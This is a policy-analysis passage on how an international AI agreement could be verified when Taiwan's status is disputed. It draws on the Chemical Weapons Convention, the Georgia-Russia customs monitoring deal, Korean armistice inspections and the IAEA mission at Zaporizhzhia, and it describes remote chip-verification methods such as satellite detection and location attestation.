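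Chen Ching-chih (2001), a Taiwanese trade official, reported in *赴美加考察CWC列管丙類化學物質貿易管理制度報告*, written after a study trip to the United States and Canada, that the ban on Schedule 2 chemicals had done little damage. Taiwan had the world's eleventh-largest chemical industry, but a 1998 survey had found only a few companies importing these chemicals, worth about NT$2 million a year. Schedule 3 chemicals were the greater worry, because makers of semiconductors, medicines and pesticides depended on them and the parties were about to review the trade. No ban on Schedule 3 sales has followed, at least in the United States, where the regulations in force in August 2026 still allowed them.

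The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Weapons Convention Requirements* (1999) somewhat weakens the view that official dealings confer standing. It requires a certificate from "the government of the importing destination" and names issuing agencies for only two places, Israel and Taiwan. For Taiwan it lists three, including the Board of Foreign Trade and the administration of the science park in Hsinchu. American exporters therefore rely on a Taiwanese agency's assurances about dangerous chemicals under a published federal rule, yet the United States still does not recognise Taiwan.

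There is no agreement even on whether Taiwan is outside the convention. The American list of parties includes Macau under China and does not mention Taiwan, so American exporters have to treat Taiwan as a non-party. But according to Chen, OPCW staff told a manager at the American Chemistry Council, an industry association, that China's membership already covered Taiwan. Leaving Taiwan out was therefore not neutral either, because Washington could apply the ban only by treating the island as separate from China's membership.

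In 2001 Chen's delegation sought substitutes for membership. It asked Washington and Ottawa to support an observer's seat for Taiwan at the OPCW, or to treat Taiwan as if it were a party. It also proposed separate agreements with the OPCW and with each of the two governments, modelled on the arrangement under which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites. The Canadians said that Taiwan already resembled a party in spirit and in substance, and found the nuclear model instructive. The Americans thought the chances of success were very low. They said that the nuclear model probably did not fit because the convention was a security treaty, and that the OPCW took most decisions by consensus. They advised Taiwan to reach an understanding with Beijing first.

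Analysts at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, pointed Chen's delegation to a simpler precedent that had required only one government's judgement. The US government had announced in its official gazette that Taiwan was complying with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-damaging chemicals, and so had lifted an embargo. Chen nevertheless recommended that Taipei set up its own system of plant inspections and consider admitting OPCW inspectors, in the hope of ending the Schedule 2 ban. Taipei was therefore willing to discuss inspections, and the obstacle was getting inspectors to come.

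By 2007 the gap had begun to worry American officials in Taipei. The American Institute in Taiwan's *CWC-Restricted Chemicals in Taiwan* (2007), a secret cable that later leaked, reported that China had become the only acknowledged foreign supplier of Taiwan's Schedule 2 chemicals, whose users included chip factories. Beijing called these shipments "internal transfers" and held that the export ban did not cover them. For Schedule 3 chemicals, it accepted certificates from private industry associations in Taiwan, while other parties had to obtain them from Taiwan's trade ministry. This was convenient for buyers and spared Beijing from accepting documents from a Taiwanese ministry. But Beijing had no way to check what happened to the chemicals after they arrived.

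The American Institute in Taiwan saw no sign of a chemical weapons programme there. The institute, an interested party, concluded that Beijing benefited from the stalemate and had little incentive to end it. A Chinese official had claimed to be open to pragmatic solutions, but one of Beijing's suggestions was that Taiwan first accept the "one China" principle.

The institute therefore discussed inspections by officials from Australia, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. The Taiwanese officials liked the idea and were willing to consider opening military as well as civilian plants, subject to approval at the highest level. They would not accept inspectors from China. It is unclear whether anything came of the proposal.

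Taiwan has also adopted other countries' rules on its own. Kassenova (2011), in *A 'Black Hole' in the Global Nonproliferation Regime*, found that Taiwan had copied the control lists of all four major export-control groups into its national list, although it could not join any of them. Enforcement was weaker, and the people responsible for fourteen illegal shipments to North Korea received minimum suspended sentences. Taiwan could adopt the rules without raising the question of recognition, but doing so gave outsiders no right to inspect its plants.

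The convention is good evidence that a claimant state's objection can keep a territory out of an inspection system for decades. It is weaker evidence about whether inspections would have made Taiwan more of a state, because there were none.

### A fixed bar or a political choice

Hsieh says that Beijing has no fixed position on official dealings with Taiwan, because it accepted Taiwan's agreements with New Zealand and Singapore when Ma Ying-jeou was president but has accepted nothing similar since. If Beijing considered such dealings unacceptable in themselves, it would have had to object to those agreements too.

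The Taiwan Affairs Office's own account in China Daily supports him. Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, and the assembly of the UN's civil aviation agency as a guest in 2013, both times as "Chinese Taipei". Beijing then withdrew its support. The office's explanation is that the Democratic Progressive Party, which took office in 2016, refuses to acknowledge the 1992 Consensus, an understanding that both sides belong to one China. (The Kuomintang adds that each side may say for itself what China means.)

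By 2021, China's ambassador in Geneva was calling a proposal to invite Taiwan to the World Health Assembly as an observer illegal and contrary to the WHO's constitution (China Daily, 2021). In 2024 the assembly kept the proposal off its agenda for the eighth consecutive year, according to *WHA rejects Taiwan-related proposal again; 'one-China principle must not be challenged'* (Xu, 2024). But Taiwan had previously attended as an observer for eight years without any such objection from Beijing, so observer status cannot have been unlawful in itself.

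Beijing can defend this as consistent. It says the earlier invitations followed consultations and respected the one-China principle. On that account, a delegation represents part of China if its government accepts one China, but claims to represent a separate state if its government denies it. Beijing is therefore also applying a test of intention, in this case Taipei's. The test is political because a Taiwanese election can change the result.

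Part of Beijing's position does look fixed. It refuses to let Taiwan become a full member of organisations for states, and the Chemical Weapons Convention is one example. China's 2015 report on the convention says the government was still looking for a good solution for Taiwan, even though Ma was president at the time and Beijing still supported Taiwan's observer seat in Geneva. Better relations had not been enough to bring Taiwan's chemical plants under inspection.

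One possible reason is that an observer at a health assembly takes on no obligations, while a party to an arms-control treaty must make declarations, admit inspectors and answer to the other parties for a breach. An AI agreement would require the same. Beijing might still let Taiwan take on these obligations, but so far its condition has been that Taipei accept one China. Lai's government refuses to do so, though a Kuomintang government might accept its own version of one China.

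## The view that a third party should inspect

Taiwan's officials liked the idea of German or Australian inspectors in their chemical plants but ruled out Chinese ones. If rivals refuse each other's inspectors, an obvious alternative is to send inspectors from an international body, a neutral state or a private firm.

A government can let in a Swiss auditor without accepting that its rival has any right to inspect. The rivals need not sign the same document or write to each other, since each can deal with the inspector separately. The findings should also be harder to dismiss. If American inspectors reported that ten thousand chips were missing, Beijing could call the report propaganda, but it would have more trouble saying that about a report from an inspector it had helped to choose.

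### How often treaties use outside inspectors

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, used a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They distinguish between inspection by the parties themselves, by an organisation that the treaty creates, and by an existing organisation. Under bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases and institutions inspected in 4.9%. Under multilateral treaties, institutions inspected in 47.4% of cases.

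Their main explanation is practical. Two states can manage visits to each other, but a treaty with a hundred members has almost 5,000 pairs of states. They add that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. This is plausible, but the figures show only who inspected, not whether governments believed the results.

The published summary also doesn't sort the cases by whether the parties recognised each other, so it can't show whether third parties help when recognition is missing. The bilateral treaties it names are between Washington and Moscow, which had recognised each other since 1933. Going by the figures, an agreement between only the United States and China would probably rely on mutual inspection, and a third party becomes attractive mainly because of Taiwan.

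Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend creating a new inspectorate for AI rather than giving the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) extra duties. They also want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically, because states have tended not to demand challenge inspections of suspected violators backed by a great power. An automatic trigger would also help where authority is in dispute, because Beijing would not have to address an accusation to Taipei, and nobody would have to decide whether Taipei had the standing to accuse Beijing.

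Neutral experts may be hard to find. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Andersson Sundén and colleagues treat this gap as a problem for recruitment and retention, and it is also one for neutrality. Many of the people who understand advanced chips work for American, Chinese or Taiwanese companies, or hope to, and at least one party would have reason to distrust each of them.

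### Customs monitoring between Georgia and Russia

Georgia and Russia have agreed on a private inspector for trade through disputed territory. They fought a war in August 2008, after which Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, as independent states. Georgia considers both regions occupied by Russia. The two governments broke off diplomatic relations, and Switzerland agreed to represent their interests, as the Swiss government's *Successful mediation between Russia and Georgia by Switzerland* (2011) explains.

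Russia then needed Georgia's consent to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). According to IDFI's *Negotiations between Georgia and Russian Federation about the World Trade Organization (WTO)*, Georgia wanted clarity about the legal status of the checkpoints between Russia and the two regions, and a right to monitor them. Swiss mediators got the two sides to sign a customs agreement in Geneva on 9 November 2011.

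*Agreement between the Government of Georgia and the Government of the Russian Federation* never mentions Abkhazia or South Ossetia. It creates three trade corridors and defines each by points on a map grid, the first of which is 576170 E, 4817809 N in zone 37T. Plotting the points shows that one corridor crosses Abkhazia, another crosses South Ossetia and the third follows the road over the undisputed border. The customs terminals at the ends have letters from A to F instead of place names.

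National customs officers control the goods at each terminal under their own country's law. They put an electronic seal on every cargo that enters a corridor and track it by GPS. Staff of a neutral private company watch the officers check documents and examine suspicious cargo. The company receives data from the customs declarations and can recommend that officers open a particular cargo, but it cannot open one itself. It also audits the trade figures that both governments send to the WTO.

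Civil.ge, a Georgian news site, points out that the monitors would work at the ends of the corridors, outside Abkhazia and South Ossetia. They need no permission from the authorities there. If a sealed lorry enters at one terminal and leaves at another, the company can compare the two records without taking a position on whose land the lorry crossed.

The agreement also limits direct dealings between the two governments. A "neutral third Party", which each government designates in a separate memorandum, draws up a list of suitable companies and picks one after consulting both governments. Georgia then signs a contract with the company for the work in Georgia, and Russia signs one with an identical mandate for the work in Russia. Both governments pay into a trust fund that the third party administers, including a deposit worth three months' work so that monitoring can continue if a payment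 is late. A Joint Committee that includes a member from the third party handles disputes, and either government can take a dispute to binding arbitration if it is unresolved after a month.

An AI agreement could copy the separate contracts. One inspection firm could sign matching contracts with Washington, Beijing, and either a ministry in Taipei or the owner of a fab, and no government would have a contract with another. Beijing tolerated something similar when it accepted certificates from private Taiwanese associations for chemicals it sold to the island.

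However, the dispute still affects the paperwork despite the grid points. For each shipment, the company receives the countries of dispatch, origin and destination. An exporter of Abkhaz hazelnuts would have to name a country, and Georgian and Russian customs would expect different answers.

### Two readings of the same agreement

Each government said the text supported its own position. *Crossing Borders, Validating Sovereignty* (Alexseev, 2012) quotes Georgia's president, Mikheil Saakashvili, as saying that international monitoring would begin "within the internationally recognized borders of Georgia". Another Georgian official said Russia had "actually recognized a uniform trade regime with Georgia", according to Civil.ge.

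Six weeks after the signing, the Russian diplomat Alexander Lukashevich claimed nearly the opposite. He argued that reporting trade under WTO procedures would become a feature of Abkhazia and South Ossetia's status as independent customs territories. Georgia would have terminals on its side of the line with each region, so he concluded that those lines were customs borders like the one between Georgia and Russia. He also claimed that Georgia had given up its right to restore its border posts where the two regions meet Russia.

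Alexseev concludes that Moscow was using trade rules to build up the statehood of its client states. The agreement does not require Lukashevich's reading, but it does not exclude that reading either, because it has no saving clause. This ambiguity probably allowed both governments to sign. The result is discouraging for the third-party view, because the parties had a neutral mediator, a neutral company and a text without place names, and they still argued about recognition within weeks.

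Lukashevich's comments on the monitoring were more damaging. He said that the company had no right to interfere with Russian customs, and that Georgia would not see data that Moscow chose to restrict. He added that neither Russia nor Georgia could answer for whether the electronic seals worked inside Abkhazia and South Ossetia, because those two "states" had not signed. So no signatory accepted responsibility for the seals on the stretch of road where smugglers would be most likely to open a lorry.

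### What became of the customs monitors

The agreement took effect when Russia joined the WTO in 2012, but the monitoring did not start then. Georgia signed its contract with SGS, a Swiss inspection company, in December 2017, and Russia's customs service signed its own in May 2018, according to Civil.ge's *Moscow Signs Contracts on Georgia-Russia Trade Monitoring*. The Swiss government then announced in *Switzerland's Good Offices* that the conditions for carrying out the agreement were in place. The Joint Committee first met on 6 February 2019 with a Swiss chair, according to *First meeting of the Joint Committee supervising the implementation of the agreement*. In March, a working group was still trying to settle the remaining disagreements, the Georgian Institute of Politics notes.

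It is unclear whether the monitors ever began work. The agreement requires monitoring but doesn't oblige anyone to open a route, so customs points could be ready but unused, as Caucasus Watch's *Russian-Georgian customs point dispute* explains. In January 2026, two Abkhaz commentators still described regular transit through Abkhazia as likely to start, according to JAMnews' *'Covert imports into Russia from Georgia via Abkhazia'*. A private company had nearly finished a terminal in Abkhazia's Gali district. Some small trade does cross the line. In OC Media's *Head of Abkhazia’s Gali district talks economy, infrastructure, and social issues*, the district head says that more than 2,000 people and 200 vehicles cross to the Georgian side each day, carrying hazelnuts and other goods duty-free as hand luggage.

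One likely reason for the delay is that Georgia lost its leverage once Russia had joined the WTO. Russia got what it wanted on the day the agreement took effect, years before any monitor could have started work at a terminal. An AI agreement would work better if inspections began before the parties received what they bargained for.

The Abkhaz authorities are another obstacle. The agreement gave them no role, but they control the road. Commentators in JAMnews pointed out that several Abkhaz presidential decrees ban trade with Georgia and that Abkhazia has no legal framework for the transit. An agreement that leaves out an authority to avoid recognising it may still need that authority's cooperation.

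The design would also catch less in Taiwan. The monitored goods pass through Abkhazia and South Ossetia, so monitors on either side can compare what goes in with what comes out. Taiwan makes the chips, so monitors at foreign ports could count the ones that arrived but would miss those that stayed on the island or went to ports without monitors.

### Neutral states as inspectors in Korea

The Korean armistice of July 1953 created an inspectorate of neutral states, which began work. Military commanders signed the armistice, and its text refers to opposing "sides" and to territory under their "military control" ("The World and Japan" Database, 1953). Inspectors could therefore travel in both parts of Korea without anyone having to say which government was legitimate.

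The armistice restricted the troops and weapons that each side could bring into Korea. A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission had to check compliance by stationing teams at named ports of entry and making special inspections elsewhere, as Jonsson describes in a study of the commission. The neutral commission reported to a joint military commission, which passed the reports to the commanders. Switzerland and Sweden sat on the neutral commission for the southern side, and Poland and Czechoslovakia for the northern side, according to the Swiss diplomatic archive Dodis.

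Access was a problem almost from the start. According to Papers Past's *Arms Inspection In Korea*, a newspaper editorial from June 1956, the Swedish member told a United Nations committee in 1954 that there had been no control in North Korea for many months, and Sweden recommended abolishing the commission the next year. In May 1955 the commission proposed to station teams at three ports instead of five and to staff each team from two nations instead of four, according to a letter summarised in Dodis (1955). Papers Past's *Korean Truce Supervision* reported that three teams remained on each side a year later.

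The United States, which led the United Nations Command in the South, decided to end the inspections there. On 4 May 1956 an American official told allied diplomats that the command planned to stop the commission's activities in its territory for as long as the Communist side was in default (Office of the Historian, *141. Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, May 4, 1956*). The command announced the decision on 31 May, describing it as a provisional suspension and a "remedial step" (Office of the Historian, *164. Editorial Note*).

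The Communist side offered to accept a temporary withdrawal if it could still send periodic inspection teams to the South. The command refused, according to Papers Past's *Expulsion in Korea*. The commission's arms inspections ended that year, but Swiss and Swedish officers have stayed at Panmunjom, on the armistice line.

The inspections broke down because one side thought that only its own ports were getting proper scrutiny. Recognition had little to do with it, since the armistice had dealt with status well enough for the teams to start work. The choice of inspectors can't have helped, because with two members from each camp, either side could suspect half of the commission of working for the other. The Georgian agreement is better in this respect, because one third party appoints one company for both sides.

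### The nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia

The teams in South Korea left because the army that controlled the ports told them to go. The hardest objection to the third-party view is that even a neutral inspector needs permission from whoever controls access to the site. The problem gets worse when another government claims the territory.

Russian forces have controlled the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine since March 2022, and Russia claims to have annexed the region around it. The IAEA has kept a team there since September 2022, usually of three or four people. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025), it is present at this and other Ukrainian nuclear sites to help reduce the risk of an accident. Inspectors who check that nobody diverts nuclear material often travel with these teams. These inspectors work under Ukraine's safeguards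 agreement with the IAEA, although Ukraine reported in March 2022 that it had lost control of the material at Zaporizhzhia.

The legal invitation therefore comes from Kyiv, which asked for the Agency's help, while Russia controls admission. The split would be roughly the same if Beijing invited chip inspectors and Taipei let them in. The comparison is only about who controls access, since nearly all states regard Zaporizhzhia as Ukrainian land under occupation, whereas Taiwan's government has run the island for decades. Still, the mission is evidence that an inspection can go on for years when the inviting and admitting governments reject each other's claims.

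The Agency takes care to keep its position on status separate from its dealings at the plant. In its report, it cites the UN General Assembly resolution that declared Russia's attempted annexation invalid and says that it "complies with this resolution." When the report mentions a Russian body at the plant, such as the nuclear regulator Rostekhnadzor, a footnote refers back to that paragraph and works like a saving clause. In June 2025, for example, Rostekhnadzor told the team that it was inspecting two reactors before deciding on Russian operating licences. The Agency reported this with the footnote attached, and said elsewhere that the reactors' Ukrainian licences would expire within months.

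The IAEA's member states used a similar formula in a September 2024 resolution, quoted in another IAEA report. They asked Russia for timely access "to and from" the plant until Russia returns it to Ukraine. The word "until" lets them demand access from the occupier without accepting that it has any right to be there.

### Which road the inspectors take

None of this wording covered the teams' journey. For more than two years, they travelled from Ukrainian-held territory across the front line. Then the IAEA announced that it had called off an attempt to replace the team because the journey had become too dangerous, even though Russia and Ukraine had both given written assurances.

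In early March 2025, three new IAEA inspectors reached the Zaporizhia nuclear plant entirely through Russia and Russian-held territory, replacing four whose departure had been delayed. The plant's Russian management called it "of fundamental importance" that the route had crossed "the territory of the Russian Federation" for the first time, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA staff rotation complete at Zaporizhia following delay*. Russia counts the occupied part of Ukraine as part of that territory.

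Ukraine sent the Agency a formal protest. Its foreign ministry said that several IAEA employees had violated the country's sovereignty and territorial integrity, but blamed Russian blackmail (Kyiv Independent's *Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant*). It accused Russia of refusing security guarantees for the route through government-held territory, and called the journey a humanitarian evacuation rather than a staff rotation (Ukrinform's *IAEA rotates staff at Zaporizhzhia NPP via Russian-occupied territory*). It also claimed that Russia had in effect held the previous team at the plant for 80 days (United24 Media's *Ukraine files formal protest over unauthorized IAEA staff rotation at Zaporizhzhia NPP*). Kyiv said that Russia was undermining the Agency's authority and independence (South China Morning Post's *Ukraine accuses Russia of undermining UN nuclear watchdog*, 2025).

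A reporter asked the Agency's head, Rafael Grossi, whether he worried about appearing to legitimise the situation. He answered that he could not risk his experts' lives and that "any other political consideration was out of place" (World Nuclear News' *Grossi*, 2025). He also said he had discussed the matter with President Zelensky and Ukraine's foreign minister, and that the team had gone through Russia "exceptionally" (Ukrinform's *IAEA rotatation at ZNPP done via Russian-controlled territory for security reasons*).

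Grossi's decision is easy to defend, because the alternative was to leave four people in a war zone or risk three more on the front line. But calling the route technical did not stop either government from giving it a political meaning. Although the inspectors' employer, task and legal position had not changed, Ukraine considered the new route a violation of its sovereignty, and the plant's Russian managers saw it as a reason to celebrate.

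Both reactions also limit what anyone can infer about recognition. Ukraine's protest makes it harder to claim that it accepted the new route, much as Beijing protests dealings with Taipei to avoid acquiescing in them. The Agency had no intention of recognising Russia's annexation and said so repeatedly, so the drafters of saving clauses would argue, probably correctly, that nothing changed in law. But Kyiv's willingness to cooperate also matters to the Agency, and a correct legal position doesn't guarantee it.

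### The mission in 2026

The mission has continued. It completed its 33rd rotation in April 2026, with Russia's defence ministry, National Guard and interior ministry providing security, according to Interfax's *IAEA rotates its Zaporozhye NPP mission* (2026). On 20 November, *Regular rotation of IAEA inspectors takes place at Zaporozhye NPP*, from the Russian state agency TASS, reported that the 37th team, of four specialists, had begun work, again with a Russian escort. The report describes the plant as a subsidiary of Rosatom, Russia's nuclear corporation, and doesn't mention the route. The plant's management says the Agency decides who visits and when, in coordination with Russia, and doesn't mention Ukraine (Javan Online's *توجیه گروسی در خصوص عدم محکومیت حملات اوکراین به نیروگاه زاپروژیه* (2026), an Iranian report citing Interfax).

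Access is still incomplete. In 2025 the plant kept the team out of the central warehouse and the western part of the turbine halls, where the team had reported a military presence. Security staff sometimes prevented open conversations with workers. The IAEA said such restrictions limited its ability to report impartially and objectively. In September 2026 the *EU Statement on Agenda item 7* (2026) noted that the IAEA still had only a limited ability to assess whether both sides were respecting its safety principles for the plant, and called on Russia to grant unrestricted access.

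But the Agency has done things that neither government could have done alone. It brokers local ceasefires so that workers can repair the power lines the plant needs to cool its reactors. In spring 2026 it was negotiating with both governments over repairs to the main line, according to a statement on ReliefWeb. The European Union credited Grossi with a seventh local ceasefire by September. On 25 November the plant lost all outside power for the 28th time, and the Agency was soon working on a ninth ceasefire, according to Report's *IAEA seeks local ceasefire after Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant loses external power* (2026). Deutschlandfunk's *IAEA besorgt wegen weiteren Stromausfalls am Atomkraftwerk Saporischschja* (2026) also reported the outage and the talks.

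To remain acceptable to both governments, the Agency says less than either would like. According to Javan Online, when Grossi was asked in November 2026 why the Agency did not say who was attacking the plant, he answered that it was made up of observers, not political analysts, and had to be able to independently verify what it said. This rule is reasonable, but it limits how much a neutral inspector can help with enforcement. An inspector who found ten thousand chips missing from a Taiwanese fab could report the gap with some authority. It would often be harder to verify whether the factory had hidden them, a customer had diverted them or a government had ordered it, so the parties would go back to accusing each other.

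In Taiwan, at least, inspectors would not have to cross a front line. IAEA inspectors have entered through Taipei's border controls for decades, and a new inspectorate could presumably do the same if Beijing agreed not to object. But Beijing might ask for more, such as having the inspectors fly in from Shanghai on a permit it had issued. Taipei could accept that flight as an ordinary arrival from abroad, or refuse it because Beijing's permit made it look like a domestic trip within China. Before the first visit, the parties would need to agree on the route and on how the inspectors would leave if the government controlling the entry point closed it while they were inside.

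## The view that less physical access means less dispute

The parties to an AI agreement could check each other with satellites, electricity data, trade records and signals from the chips, and send inspectors to a site only when something looked wrong. Until then, nobody would have to agree on a route for inspectors. Beijing and Taipei would also have no reason to argue about who invites the inspectors, lets them in and grants them immunity, which are three of the seven points at which an inspection raises the question of status. Someone would still have to sign the agreement under some name, receive the findings and answer for a breach.

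Many remote methods still need local cooperation. Some require no visits but depend on, for instance, a power company handing over its records. Others work remotely only after someone has entered the site to install a device.

### Watching from outside

Satellites suit disputed territory because a government can photograph a Taiwanese data centre from orbit without asking Taipei for anything. Beijing would therefore struggle to claim that the government had recognised Taiwan. Cold War arms treaties barred the parties from interfering with each other's satellites.

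*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly the load of 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. A data centre of that size can fit into a fairly small building, but it needs cooling towers of a kind usually found beside much larger buildings. Smaller data centres use the same cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels. The estimate comes from a single public study, whose image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and none below. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better.

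Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but they need access to the airspace. Flying over Taiwan would mean asking Taipei for permission, and Beijing claims the same airspace. Electricity records can reveal the high, steady load of a data centre, but only if the utility shares them. Taiwan's main utility is state-owned, so asking for its meter readings would mean asking the government.

Trade and company records cover more chips than satellites do. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But a verifier who knows the owner still doesn't know which building the chips are in. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, limited to large and visible sites, accounted for only 15% of the chips. Shipping documents could fill some of the gap, but Avellar and Grunewald (2026),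 in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate checks of export documents as low in effectiveness, partly because people can forge the documents. For goods leaving Taiwan, the documents also come from Taipei's customs officers, so a verifier who uses them relies on an official act of a disputed authority, much as American chemical exporters already do when they accept Taiwanese certificates.

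Even a complete map of data centres would not show what their chips are computing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, therefore argues that satellites and other unilateral methods are of limited use for enforcing rules on computation. Satellites could help enforce a cap on the number of large data centres, but enforcing a ban on certain kinds of AI training would require information from inside them.

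### How a chip can prove what and where it is

A chip can supply some of that information itself by sending a cryptographically signed report about its identity, location or software, a process called remote attestation. Each of the three steps in the location check requires the verifier to trust somebody.

At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key and keeps a matching public key. Others can use the public key to check the chip's signatures but not to forge them. The verifier has to trust that the manufacturer gave every chip a different key, kept no copies of the secret keys and published an accurate list of the public keys. For most of the leading AI chips, the list would come from Nvidia, an American company whose chips TSMC makes in Taiwan.

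The chip then has to show that it holds the key. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. Because the number is new each time, an earlier reply can't be recorded and reused. This step assumes that the key has never left the chip, which is the weakness MIRI warns about.

Finally, the landmark measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 200,000 kilometres per second in a typical fibre-optic cable, according to a draft internet standard from the IETF (2026). The greatest possible distance from the landmark is half the round-trip time multiplied by that speed.

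Suppose a landmark in Taipei receives a signed reply after 5 milliseconds. The signal travels at 200,000 kilometres per second and had at most 2.5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of Taipei. That circle includes all of Taiwan's main island, but also Fuzhou, a Chinese city about 250 kilometres away. The reply would rule out Fuzhou only if it arrived in less than 2.5 milliseconds. A chip in Kaohsiung, in southern Taiwan, is about 300 kilometres from Taipei and could not reply that quickly, so the verifier would need a second landmark further south.

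The check can show that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far from one, because cable detours and equipment delays mean a slow reply may come from a chip next door. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) makes the same point and concludes that enforcement needs honest landmarks close to the chips. For Taiwan, that means servers on the island. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that chip manufacturers should run the landmarks. This would help, since a company's server in a rented rack looks much less official than a foreign inspector at the border, but the government in Taipei could still switch the server off.

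Satellite navigation would not remove the need for landmarks. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS is too vulnerable to false signals and often cannot be received inside a data centre.

The result of a location check does not have to name a country. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that measures its own distance from a landmark and reports only that it is "in an allowable area". An AI agreement could define that area by map coordinates, as Georgia and Russia did for their trade corridors, without stating whether the chip was in "Taiwan, China" or "the Republic of China".

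Avellar and Grunewald note that a chip can respond to a landmark only once it is in a data centre and connected to a network. The method therefore cannot locate chips as they leave a Taiwanese factory, which is the stage where Taiwan matters most. Some secure data centres also deliberately keep their machines off the internet. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists this as an open research question, along with how accurate the distance estimates would be in and around countries under chip export controls.

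### Six layers and what they need from the host

The parties would want to know more than location. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say a verifier has to check that uses of AI chips are declared honestly and follow the rules, and that there are no large undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could eventually be sufficient alone. Used together, the layers would compensate for each other's failures.

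| Layer | How it works | Entry to the site | Local cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps traces of its activity for confidential analysis | None in routine use, though someone may have to replace insecure chips | The operator keeps the features switched on and passes on the records |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared use | To install and examine the devices | The operator leaves them in place |
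| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and trusted computers re-run part of the declared work | To install and examine the sensors | The operator supplies the declared work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | None | Legal protection helps, but a determined employee can do without it |
| Interviews | Interviewers question staff and look for inconsistencies | None if the staff can travel | The employer and usually the government let staff take part |
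| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and cyber operations | None by agreement | None |

Only the last layer works without anyone's cooperation, but it is poorly suited to settling disputes. Baker and colleagues describe it as more adversarial than the others and harder for third parties to verify. If Chinese intelligence reported that a Taiwanese company was hiding chips, Taipei would dismiss the report, and Beijing could hardly reveal its sources to prove the claim.

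Whistleblowing needs little technology, and Baker and colleagues consider it close to ready. In Taiwan it would probably need more government help than elsewhere. An engineer who passed production figures to a body that included Beijing might be prosecuted at home, unless Taipei had agreed in advance to protect such reports.

Network taps and sensors are a compromise, because somebody has to enter the data centre to install them and perhaps return to check for tampering, but one or two visits raise fewer questions of status than monthly ones. Local contractors could even make these visits, as long as every party had examined the devices beforehand. Avellar and Grunewald describe a similar pattern for fixed cameras, which are invasive only during installation.

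Remote checks can also be agreed with a company instead of a government. Inspectors need a government's permission to cross its border, but a company can agree to keep a device switched on as a condition of buying the chips. Hsieh's private offices also avoided official signatures, but a sales contract does so more convincingly because companies sign such contracts anyway. The arrangement would still fail if the government forbade the company to comply.

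### What pessimistic assumptions do to access

Harack and colleagues test their proposals against four pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers will be able to train large models across many separate data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve quickly, so that a given number of chips can produce much more capable systems. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to regulate even this work in detail.

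The first two assumptions make small data centres important, and satellites miss these sites. A verifier who could once have relied on satellite photographs would need cooperation from many more sites. The other two assumptions make states less willing to let inspectors inside. Together, the four assumptions favour devices over both satellites and inspectors, because a well-designed device can check a small site without revealing its secrets.

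This is a reasonable way to plan for a long agreement, but the devices are not ready. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. That work would include building special verification hardware for data centres and a mutually verified data centre, a facility that both sides trust to run confidential checks. One option they discuss is putting this facility in a neutral location. That is probably the only workable choice for an agreement involving Taiwan, since a shared facility on either side of the strait would bring back the question of who is host.

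### Prototypes and products up to late 2026

Location checks are the most developed, mainly because the United States wants to stop smugglers from taking restricted chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100 chips. They estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and that a network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is very little for this industry.

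Nvidia has since released Fleet Intelligence, an initially optional tool that data-centre operators can use to monitor their own chips. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use it, so that the US Commerce Department could audit which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the world's total. Its value for verification is limited because, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, it does not send data directly to Nvidia and cannot by itself identify smuggled chips. Nvidia will keep inspecting customers' sites in person.

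Sources disagree about whether the industry could do more. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way of verifying where exported AI chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that they could of course do it, but they put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence legislation, which Congress had yet to pass.

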